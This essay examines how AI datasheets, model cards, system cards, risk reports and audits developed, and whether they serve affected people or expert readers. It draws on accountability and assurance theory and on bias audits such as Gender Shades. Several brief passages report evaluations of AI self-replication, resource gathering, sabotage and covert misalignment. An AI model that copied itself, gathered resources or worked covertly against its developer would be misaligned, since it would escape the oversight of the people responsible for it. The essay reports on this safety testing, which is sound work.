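# AI documentation and audits: from public accountability to risk assurance

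## What AI documentation and audits are, and the claim that their purpose changed

AI documentation is a structured written account of a dataset, a trained model or a whole AI system, which its builders usually publish so that others can judge what it does and where it fails. An AI audit assesses a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated expectations. Between 2018 and 2022, AI ethics researchers proposed several such documents and audits, at a time when commercial software was turning out to work worse for some groups of people than others. The best-known documents today come from the companies that build the most capable AI models. They can run to hundreds of pages, with long sections on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or act against its developer's wishes.

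This history can be read as a loss, in which tools meant to help the public hold companies to account became tools for reassuring officials and investors. That reading combines several questions of fact, which may well have different answers.

### The documents and the audit

| Instrument | What it is | Who produces it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A record of why and how a dataset came about, what it contains and what people should use it for | The dataset's creators | Alongside the collection and upkeep of the data |
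| Model card | A short document on a trained model's intended uses, limits and measured performance, broken down by group | The model's developer | On release of the model |
| System card | A report on an AI system's properties, tests and risks | The developer | Now usually on release of a major new model |
| Audit | An assessment of a system or organisation against stated expectations | Insiders or outsiders | Before or after a system goes into use |
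| Safety framework | A policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them | The developer | Ahead of the models it covers, with later revisions |
| Risk report | An assessment of the overall risk from a developer's models, with its reasons for carrying on | The developer | Every three to six months at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models |

A datasheet or a card is its writer's own account. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) warns readers not to take a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit, by contrast, as a systematic examination by a qualified party of what an organisation does, records and claims. The audit is meant to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant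 standards. The paper calls for outsiders to audit the leading AI companies, with deep access to the companies' private information.

Much outside scrutiny is more limited than the audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed one section of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The review was useful, but much more limited than such an audit.

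Safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards overlap, and Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the clearest account of how they fit together. Anthropic issues a system card with each new model, but it issues risk reports on a schedule. Each risk report covers every model that the company offers to the public on a given date, plus some that it uses only internally, and must give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report. Anthropic acknowledges that risk reports and system cards share a lot of content.

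### From datasheets to risk reports

The sequence begins in March 2018, when Gebru and colleagues first circulated their proposal for datasheets. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Dataset creators were to answer a list of questions by hand so that they would think about what they were collecting.

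Model cards applied the idea to models instead of data. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed them as records of one to two pages. Timnit Gebru co-wrote both papers. The two sample model cards described a program that detects smiling faces and one that flags toxic comments, both narrow tools with fairly clear uses.

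The name "system card" dates from 2022, and people used it for rather different things. On 23 February, Meta announced a prototype in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). The prototype explained how Meta's Instagram app ranks the posts in a user's feed. Several models and some ordinary software do that job together, so a card for any single model would leave out most of the process. The accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), described the new card as building on datasheets and model cards. Meta hoped that both experts and nonexperts would understand the card.

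Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, gave the same name to a scorecard that presents the results of a formal audit. They drew up 56 criteria for judging software that helps decide who gets bail or credit, or that identifies people by their faces. They wanted people to be able to evaluate, challenge and even override such systems. Their system card would have reported whether a system met an outside benchmark, whereas Meta's was an explanation by the company that ran the system.

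The system cards that caught on were companies' accounts of their own systems. In April 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a document on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL·E 2. A link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows that the file was named "system-card". In 2023 OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, which has about thirty pages of text before the references. A footnote in it lists model cards, Meta's system cards and the DALL·E 2 document as inspiration, but does not cite Gursoy and Kakadiaris.

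The GPT-4 card covers an unusually wide range of harms, from bias to runaway AI, under the heading of safety. OpenAI listed invented facts, stereotypes, unequal quality of service and threats to privacy alongside weapons proliferation, cyberattacks and what it called "risky emergent behaviors". More than 50 outside experts helped probe the model. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI reported that the model probably could not yet do so.

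Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Two years later it tried out a new type of document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the first risk report under the third version of its policy in February 2026, followed by its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. The August report has 186 pages, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers three threats: AI that acts against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons.

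System cards grew as well. The card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has 319 pages, according to another LessWrong post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for two pages at most. The comparison is a little unfair, since Claude Fable 5 does far more than a smile detector, but it gives some idea of how much time and knowledge a reader now needs.

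### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and they count as developers only the companies that train such models or significantly extend what the models can do. A bank or an employer that only builds someone else's model into its own software falls outside this definition and the audits they propose, although they expect other, sector-specific checks to cover such uses. The distinction matters to anyone with a complaint about a decision, because the company that rejected a loan application, for example, is often not the company that wrote the system card.

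Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, for instance through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of AI, though usage varies. Anthropic reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and notes that a California law, SB 53, defines it with specific thresholds. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

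Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues were concerned with a different kind of harm. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. She and Gebru then tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but misclassified darker-skinned women up to 33% of the time. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system that amplified the tech industry's gender bias. Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe how algorithms used in pretrial detention decisions can indirectly factor in a defendant's income, so that poor people stay in jail, lose their jobs and become poorer.

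These harms are everyday in that they happen routinely and to one person at a time, though they can be ruinous for that person. The evidence for them also differs from the evidence for catastrophic risks. A tester can run a face recognition program on a few thousand photographs and count the mistakes for each group. For a risk such as an AI-assisted pandemic, there are no cases to count, so a developer tests for the abilities that would make one possible and argues from the results. The main section of Anthropic's August report is a chain of eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is low. Following such an argument takes expertise, so a developer would have some reason to write for experts even if it had no wish to avoid the public.

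Remedies differ too. An applicant whom a program wrongly rejects can ask for a review, a correction or compensation. After a catastrophe there may be little left to correct, so the effort goes into prevention.

Many harms fall between a misread photograph and a catastrophe. For example, a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm may contribute to a death. Frontier developers write about such cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes results on child safety, mental health and bias as well as on weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes sections on users under 18 and on mental health. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier companies to look at addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm.

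### Four claims

The idea that documentation and audits passed from the public to the experts contains four claims:

1. Researchers built the early instruments so that affected people could contest AI systems.
2. Companies write today's instruments mainly for regulators, investors and other expert readers, and mainly about catastrophic risk.
3. The new purpose displaced the old one and did not simply join it.
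4. People harmed by AI lost accountability that they used to have.

Affected people are the people a system has an effect on, whether or not they chose it or use it. Contesting a system means learning that it played a part in a decision, challenging the result and getting it corrected. Gursoy and Kakadiaris give an example from before machine learning was widely used. In 1978 the district attorney's office in Harris County, Texas, scored defendants for release on seven questions, such as whether they had family in the area. The scale was flawed, but a defendant's lawyer could understand it and so challenge it in court. Accountability is a broader relationship in which a company must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

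Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. If the latest system cards devote many pages to biological weapons, in language only a specialist could follow, that would support the claim about today's readers and subjects, but it would not show whom the cards of 2019 were for. If those were always addressed chiefly to engineers and corporate buyers, then one expert readership has replaced another, and the public was never the main audience. The founding papers give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Mitchell and colleagues named seven groups of readers and listed last the people who might use a card "to pursue remedies". Gebru and colleagues wrote for two main groups, the creators and users of datasets, and said that datasheets might also be valuable to affected communities.

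Those pages on weapons also would not establish that anyone lost something they once had. A job applicant in 2020 might have believed that a screening program had discriminated against her. If her real recourse was a lawsuit under employment law, and she could bring the same lawsuit today, then a change in what AI companies write about has not made her worse off. Her position might also have worsened because the employer now rents a general-purpose model from another company and neither will take responsibility for the result. That could happen however much either company published about bias.

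Displacement is hard to establish because a topic can shrink as a share of a document while growing in absolute terms. If bias took up only 5% of a 319-page card, that would still be about 16 pages, many times the length of an entire model card as Mitchell and colleagues conceived it. A company may also cover a topic elsewhere. Anthropic limits its safety framework to catastrophic risk and addresses other concerns through its rules for users and its research on social effects, so their absence from a risk report is weak evidence of displacement by itself. To show that one purpose pushed out the other, someone would have to find that companies once did the older kind of reporting and now do less of it because they turned to catastrophic risk.

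The claim about today's instruments concerns both who reads them and what they cover, which can vary independently. A regulator may want error rates by race, and an ordinary citizen has good reason to care about a pandemic. Anyone whom an AI-assisted attack would kill is also an affected person. In explaining why outside auditing is necessary, Brundage and colleagues write that the people most affected by frontier AI have little ability to scrutinise or contest it. The outsiders they list there are users, insurers, investors and policymakers. That list does not include people whom somebody else's AI system has misidentified or turned down, although elsewhere they include "other affected parties" among those who would gain from safer systems.

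## Accountability and assurance compared

A document can provide a good deal of accountability and almost no assurance, or the reverse. An insurer and a rejected job applicant, for example, may both read the same report on a piece of hiring software. The applicant wants someone to answer for what happened to her. This is accountability, which scholars of public administration have defined fairly exactly. The insurer wants to know how far it can trust the report's figures, which accountants call assurance.

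### Accountability as a relationship

Writers on AI often borrow their definition of accountability from Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted to establish whether the officials and agencies of the European Union answered to anyone. People used the word for almost any kind of good government, so Bovens narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is whoever can call the actor to account, such as a parliament, a court or an ombudsman. Their dealings have three stages:

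1. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, explain and justify it.
2. The forum can question the actor, either about the information or about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) illustrates the model with Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that restrained the king of England. Under one clause, the barons were to elect 25 of their number to guard the charter. If the king or his officials broke it, four of the 25 could tell the king of the offence and demand immediate redress. If he neither explained himself nor put things right, the barons could use force.

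The consequences need not be so drastic. For Bovens, they only have to be possible, and they can be informal, such as bad publicity. They can also come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot compel an agency to do anything, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. If no consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information. Kun takes the same view of AI, and adds that discussions of accountable AI tend to concentrate on the request for information and the reply, and often leave out the debate that should follow.

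Transparency therefore provides at most the first stage of accountability. A forum needs information, so Bovens treats open government as an important prerequisite, but publishing information does not ensure that any forum will examine it. A developer that publishes a 300-page system card has informed its readers and perhaps justified its decisions, but most of those readers cannot make the company answer a question. They can criticise it in public, and any damage to its reputation would count as an informal consequence. Bovens gives the example of school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands, who put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt that they had to account for themselves in public.

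The model also requires naming the forum, because a company may be thoroughly accountable to its investors and hardly at all to the people its products harm. Affected people can also be a forum. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) treats them as one in a study of 43 disputes over AI.

### Assurance as accountants define it

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for professional accountants. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on matters other than past financial results, such as a company's report on its environmental performance. Every such engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party is in charge of the matter, and often also measures it and makes a claim about it. An independent practitioner gathers evidence and tests the claim against criteria. An intended user, who must be someone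 other than the responsible party, relies on the practitioner's conclusion.

The practitioner's conclusion provides one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion on the claim. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim was materially wrong. Practitioners cannot ordinarily put a number on either level. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because practitioners test samples and their evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for frontier AI companies, the AI Assurance Levels.

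The result of an assessment depends partly on the criteria. In an example from the IAASB, two honest practitioners could assess customer satisfaction at the same company and reach different results because one counted resolved complaints and the other counted repeat purchases. The IAASB wants criteria that help the intended users make decisions, and warns that criteria designed for regulators may not suit a broader group.

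The choice of intended users therefore matters. Where many people with different interests might read a report, the practitioner may limit the intended users to "major stakeholders with significant and common interests". The IAASB mentions bankers and regulators as users who sometimes demand an assurance engagement for their own purposes. According to ICAEW's *three party relationship*, guidance from a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, a practitioner who cannot identify the users should accept the work only if there is an identifiable typical user, such as an investor. These rules do not exclude affected people, so a trade union or a patients' group could be an intended user and could help to choose the criteria. But someone has to involve them, and the party paying for the work may have no reason to do so.

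Assurance also stops earlier than accountability. It leaves the user more or less confident in a claim, and any consequences depend on powers the user already had. A bank can refuse a loan because of a bad report, but the report only informs a reader who has no such power.

### How writers on AI use the word

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) models AI audits on financial auditing. An independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other standard, using criteria precise enough to give a clear answer. Lam and colleagues prefer that the company run its own tests and the auditor check the evidence, partly because auditors who ran the tests would be judging their own work. They all worked with BABL AI, an auditing firm, and had used the method under a New York City law that requires independent bias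 audits of automated hiring tools.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues draw a sharper line between assurance and audit in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). In their usage, an audit examines what a system produces, mostly after it is in use, and looks for faults and breaches of the rules. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and helps them improve it. They chose the term "assurance" because "audit" sounds more punitive and suggests that someone has forced the inspection on the organisation. They tried the approach on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They describe the results as early evidence that the approach works.

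Accountants draw the distinction somewhat differently. The IAASB treats an audit of financial statements as a kind of assurance, which differs from other kinds mainly in its subject and level of confidence. It also places consulting and advisory work outside assurance, whereas recommendations for improvement are central to what Kim and colleagues offer. There is a good case for constructive inspection, since people may be more candid with someone who has come to help. But a friendlier and potentially voluntary process provides less of the third stage of accountability, because an organisation that volunteers for advice can presumably ignore it unless somebody else has the power to require it to act.

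### Comfort or trust

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is the best-known critic of the idea that more auditing means more accountability. Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, the environment and other fields. Power called these audits "rituals of verification" in *The Audit Society* (1997). According to the summary in *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), he argues that auditors do look for fraud, but that their main function is to produce comfort.

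An audit can reassure people without making anything safer. Mökander gives the example of safety audits, which can turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security. Lam and colleagues cite another problem, which Power called the "regress of mistrust", in which people who doubt a company come to rely on its auditor, then begin to doubt the auditor and ask for someone to check the auditor's work.

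Power was not against audits as such. In a 1994 article in The Independent, Power wrote that business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. But Power complained that Britain had let a narrow idea of auditing displace other kinds of accountability, and wanted more accountability that was public, local and face to face. Power was more cautious about displacement in *The Audit Society*. In the passage quoted in Vernon Bogdanor's review *In checking, we trust*, Power describes managerial accountability as supplementing, and perhaps displacing, accountability to voters.

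Mökander argues that systematic audits can promote trust between parties with competing interests because the procedure is regular and open. If an auditor uses the same published criteria every time, an outsider can compare companies and notice when the auditor has left something out. Readers have some basis for trusting an audit if its conclusion would have been different had the company been at fault. They can rarely check this for AI audits, since most auditors, as Lam and colleagues point out, publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Lam and colleagues would require auditors to disclose at least part of their results.

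Power's argument is probably more useful as a warning about what to check than as evidence about AI audits. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) revisits three weaknesses that critics had found in the argument: it relied heavily on Britain, tended to pick cases in which auditing had taken hold, and offered no theory of how the effects persist.

It also does not describe every audit well. Social scientists have long used "audit" for field experiments that expose discrimination. In one that Mökander describes, researchers answered job advertisements with similar invented CVs, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Buolamwini and Gebru's test of face recognition programs belongs to this tradition. Such audits tend to be adversarial and are meant to cause discomfort.

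### Auditors' access and people's rights

In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) call accountability direct when a public body opens its use of AI to everyone, and indirect when it opens it only to auditors. They think both can achieve public accountability. Auditors can see personal data and trade secrets that nobody would publish, and they have the time and training to examine them. However, the public then depends on auditors to ask the questions it would have asked.

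Loi and Spielkamp also ask who is entitled to an answer. In their example, a personnel officer uses software to rate candidates in cases for which it is unsuitable. The officer is poorly trained, short of time and under pressure from management to use the tool. An employee passed over for promotion may be entitled to an explanation from the personnel department, but not from the managers who pushed the tool, and perhaps not from the company that designed it. The officer can answer her truthfully without knowing why the software ranked her as it did, so she can receive a formal answer and learn little from it.

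*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between an agency's duty and a person's right. Its title uses two Sanskrit words that the economist Amartya Sen used to separate formal rules and institutions from what those institutions deliver to people. An agency duty binds officials through their chain of command. If an official neglects it, a superior can object, but the person affected may have no standing to do so. She can invoke a right herself. A North Carolina rule, for instance, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right.

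Governments can also add or remove these kinds of rules separately. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the US federal government told its agencies in December 2020 to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people, the chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeal, but dropped notice and the opt-out. Without notice, people may not know that AI was involved in their case, which makes the right to appeal less useful.

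Gaikwad and colleagues offer four questions for testing any instrument of AI governance:

1. Who is affected?
2. What harm is tracked?
3. Where can a person complain?
4. Who has authority to correct it?

An audit or document that covers only who is affected and what harm is tracked lets an institution see what is happening. If it also explains how people can complain and get problems corrected, it starts to give those affected something they can use. A non-specialist can check whether a document covers these points, however long or technical it is.

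The test's questions establish only whether a route to correction exists, not whether it works. Gaikwad and colleagues chose this standard so that they could assess policies before anyone could observe the outcomes. They developed the test for public policy, but it applies just as easily to a company's system card or an auditor's report. An answer missing from either document may be in another, perhaps in employment law, so they insist on reading all the instruments that govern a system together.

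### One report, two readers

In an invented example, a software company sells a program that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The software company has published figures for 200,000 applications, in which the program recommended 30% of the men and 28% of the women. An independent auditor has given limited assurance, having found nothing to suggest that these figures are materially wrong. There are no figures by age or disability.

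The insurer insures the supermarket against discrimination claims. It can see that the gap between men and women is small, that an outsider has made at least a modest check, and that nobody has reported on older applicants. It can ask the supermarket for the missing figures, demand reasonable assurance next year, raise the premium or exclude claims about age. The insurer is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense as well as a user of assurance, because the supermarket has to answer its questions or pay more.

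The applicant is 54, and the supermarket turned her down within minutes. She may not know that a program scored her. If she finds out and obtains the auditor's report, she will learn who made the program and that the report contains no results by age, which might be a useful lead for a lawyer. But she cannot learn from the report's averages why the program rejected her, and the report gives her no right to question the auditor, the software company or the supermarket.

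| Question | What the applicant finds in the auditor's report |
|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Job applicants, divided only into men and women |
| What harm is tracked? | Unequal rates of recommendation for men and women |
| Where can a person complain? | No answer |
| Who has authority to correct it? | No answer |

The table's empty rows would remain even if the report were entirely accurate or the program were better. It would help her if a rule required the supermarket to tell applicants about the program and to have a person reconsider a rejection on request. She could then ask whether anyone had tested the program on people her age, and the supermarket would have to reply.

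The insurer has a financial interest in fair hiring, but how well that interest protects applicants depends partly on whether they can bring claims, since claims cost the insurer money. If applicants hardly ever learn that a program scored them, few will sue, and the insurer can afford to overlook a bias that would otherwise be expensive.

### When a regulator or court relies on assurance

The two readers differ less when a body with legal powers uses the auditor's work. Suppose the applicant complains to an equality regulator, which orders an independent audit comparing the program's recommendations by age. The auditor finds that the program recommended 30% of applicants under 40 but 15% of those over 50. The auditor cannot make the supermarket act on this finding, but the regulator can demand an explanation, order changes and impose a fine.

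This arrangement closely resembles what Bovens calls diagonal accountability. Audit offices, inspectorates and ombudsmen mostly have few powers to enforce their findings, but they gain influence by reporting to ministers or parliaments that do have power. In the invented case, the regulator could not easily do without assurance, because it would otherwise have to take the company's word for the figures.

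A court could use the findings similarly. Kim and colleagues quote a definition of AI audits that includes those providing evidence for legal proceedings. If the applicant sued, her lawyer could question the supermarket about the results by age, the supermarket would have to explain them, and the judge could award her compensation. The case would then include all three stages of accountability, and she would be a party to them.

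The supermarket can also use this kind of evidence in its defence. It might produce the earlier report to show that it had been careful, and a judge unfamiliar with the vocabulary could mistake limited assurance about the program's treatment of men and women for a general finding that the program was fair. Even a successful case may not bring the applicant redress. A regulator that fines the supermarket has held it to account, but the applicant gets nothing unless the law also entitles her to compensation or a fresh decision.

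## Who the first model cards, datasheets and audits were written for

Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues named their intended readers, who were mostly not people like the rejected job applicant. They wanted AI to treat such people better, but they expected developers and buyers to read the documents and act on them. The outside audits of the same years did much more to serve affected people, although even those rarely got anyone's own case corrected.

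### Readers of a datasheet

Dataset creators would benefit mainly from writing a datasheet, while "dataset consumers" would read it to decide whether the data suited their purpose. A consumer here is someone who trains or tests a model on the data, such as an engineer at a bank, rather than the bank's customer. The comparison with electronics fits this readership, since a capacitor's datasheet is meant for the engineer who puts it in a circuit, not the owner of the finished radio.

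Some datasheet questions concern the people in the data. Creators state whether those people knew about the collection, consented to it and can later withdraw their consent. They also explain how to contact the dataset's maintainer. Withdrawing consent is a real remedy, but a datasheet only records whether it is available, so a creator can complete the datasheet without offering it. The remedy would also do little for someone misjudged by a model trained on the data, because that person's own data may not be in the dataset.

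Lawyers and product teams helped shape the questions. Gebru and colleagues tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies and heard from dozens of researchers, practitioners and civil servants. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which product teams were likely to avoid, so Gebru and colleagues spread those questions across the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with purely factual ones.

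This change may not have hurt affected people. A plain account of how a company collected its data would probably help a plaintiff more than the company's opinion that it obeyed the law. Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet could expose its publisher to legal risks.

### The nine sections of a model card

Model cards were intended for a broader readership, and Mitchell and colleagues described a use for each of seven groups. Machine learning practitioners could judge whether a model suited a task, and model developers could compare it with others. Software developers, organisations considering the model and individuals with some technical knowledge could choose or adapt it. Policymakers could see how it might fail people, and the people affected could understand it better or use the card to seek a remedy. The paper lists affected people last, though not necessarily as the least important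 group, and does not explain how they would use a card to obtain a remedy.

A model card might at least supply evidence of discrimination. Mitchell and colleagues recall Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done so because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. They missed that the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A model card is supposed to include results for combinations of groups, which would expose a pattern like this in a hiring program. A lawyer could present those results in court, though the remedy would still come from discrimination law.

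One of the paper's two sample cards shows what an affected person would find in practice. It covers a program from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, that scores online comments for toxicity. Suppose a woman writes "I am a lesbian and I love this town" below an article on a newspaper's site, and the site removes the comment as abusive.

| Section of the card | What the developer records | What she would find in the toxicity card |
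|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, where to send questions | Jigsaw built it in 2017; no contact address |
| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Suitable for helping human moderators and giving feedback to commenters; unsuitable for fully automated moderation or for judging individuals |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
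| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way | A measure of how well the scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing | Artificial sentences with different identity terms swapped in |
| Training data | The data used for training, as far as the developer can disclose it | Proprietary; includes comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times |
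| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Charts for the first and fifth versions of the program |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | The program ignores a commenter's history, for reasons of privacy |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | The test sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments |

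She would learn from this that if the site removed her comment without a person looking at it, the newspaper used the program in a way its developer did not intend. The results also support her suspicion about the cause, since the first version performed badly on comments containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". The fifth version treated such terms more evenly.

However, she could not learn how often the program wrongly flags comments like hers, because the card uses a measure called pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. To assess the program on one group, pinned AUC calculates this probability over comments that mention that group mixed with comments about other groups.

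Neither figure depends on the score at which a site removes a comment. A site that removes everything above 0.5 will delete more harmless comments than one that removes only those above 0.9, yet the pinned AUC is the same for both. The smile detector's card does give the rates of false alarms and misses at a stated cut-off, but it has no results by skin type because the test photographs were not labelled by skin type.

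She needs to know whether the newspaper uses this program, which version it runs, what score her comment received and whom to ask for a second look, but a model card doesn't include this information. The only way to follow up that the format provides is an address for questions, which neither sample card includes. Even with an address, she would reach the developer rather than the newspaper, and the format doesn't require either of them to reply.

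The card might still have helped her indirectly. Some users had already noticed the faults in the first version, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine model cards could help developers find such faults sooner. The developer would read the card, and the commenter would get a better program. This is plausible, but only if the developer reports honestly and acts on the results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and they also recommend outside audits and better ways for users to give feedback.

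### Affected people as advisers

Mitchell and Hanna Wallach, one of the researchers behind datasheets, took their work to the Partnership on AI in about 2018 or 2019. This group of technology companies, nonprofits and academics set out to make such documentation normal across the industry. Its *ABOUT ML Reference Document* lists the most likely readers as people who build, buy or use AI systems, along with compliance staff, external auditors and marketing groups. People affected by a model, such as someone whose credit score it assigns, also have a stake in the documents. The Partnership on AI admitted that they were less likely to know such documentation could exist, which was partly why it wanted the documents to be accessible to them.

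Affected people had some influence on the project. Panels in late 2019 included a rideshare driver and five members of low-income communities, and the Partnership on AI wanted the documents to reflect the concerns of people who might never read them. It also decided that companies would first set up documentation for internal accountability, and then discuss with advocacy groups and government agencies what outsiders needed. This order was practical, because a company that keeps no records has nothing to show anyone. But it made accountability to outsiders depend on companies' willingness to complete the first stage.

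The problem persisted as model cards spread. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, cite a concern that such documentation may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

### What developers filled in

Developers who adopted the format often left out the parts that mattered most to affected people. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained, so their figures do not measure the quality of those sections.

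| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The average card had only 191 words. Most developers explained how they had trained the model, which is useful to other developers. Fewer than one in five wrote about the model's limitations, and that share was falling. Those who gave test results tended to report averages over a whole test set, a practice that Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to change.

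Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in a smaller study, *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They checked 132 documents by hand, 30 of which did not claim to be model cards. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements to support the discussion. One company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, an omission that also makes bias harder to measure. In the sample from Hugging Face, Bhat and colleagues found only one card that discussed ethics or bias, even though the site offered training in writing model cards.

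Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards make a difference. They wrote detailed cards, in two batches, for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, and compared the models' downloads with those of similar models. The first batch had no clear effect, but weekly downloads rose by 29% in the second. Downloads are a sensible measure of what a card does for someone choosing a model, but a researcher studying what it does for affected people would have to count something else, such as successful complaints.

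### Testing the companies from outside

A company that writes its own model card chooses the tests, but an outside auditor can choose others. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) chose their own test for three commercial gender classifiers. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing set of test photographs and 86% of another, so a classifier could do well on both and still misclassify many people with darker skin. None of the three companies reported results on the existing tests in its documentation.

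For a more balanced test, Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and that together covered a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker groups. In April and May 2017 they tested the programs of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++.

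| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The highest rate is slightly above the 33% that Gebru and colleagues later cited. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the photographs but accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors. Poor photographs from some countries might have explained part of the gap, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, which had good-quality pictures of people with a wide range of skin types, and found much the same pattern.

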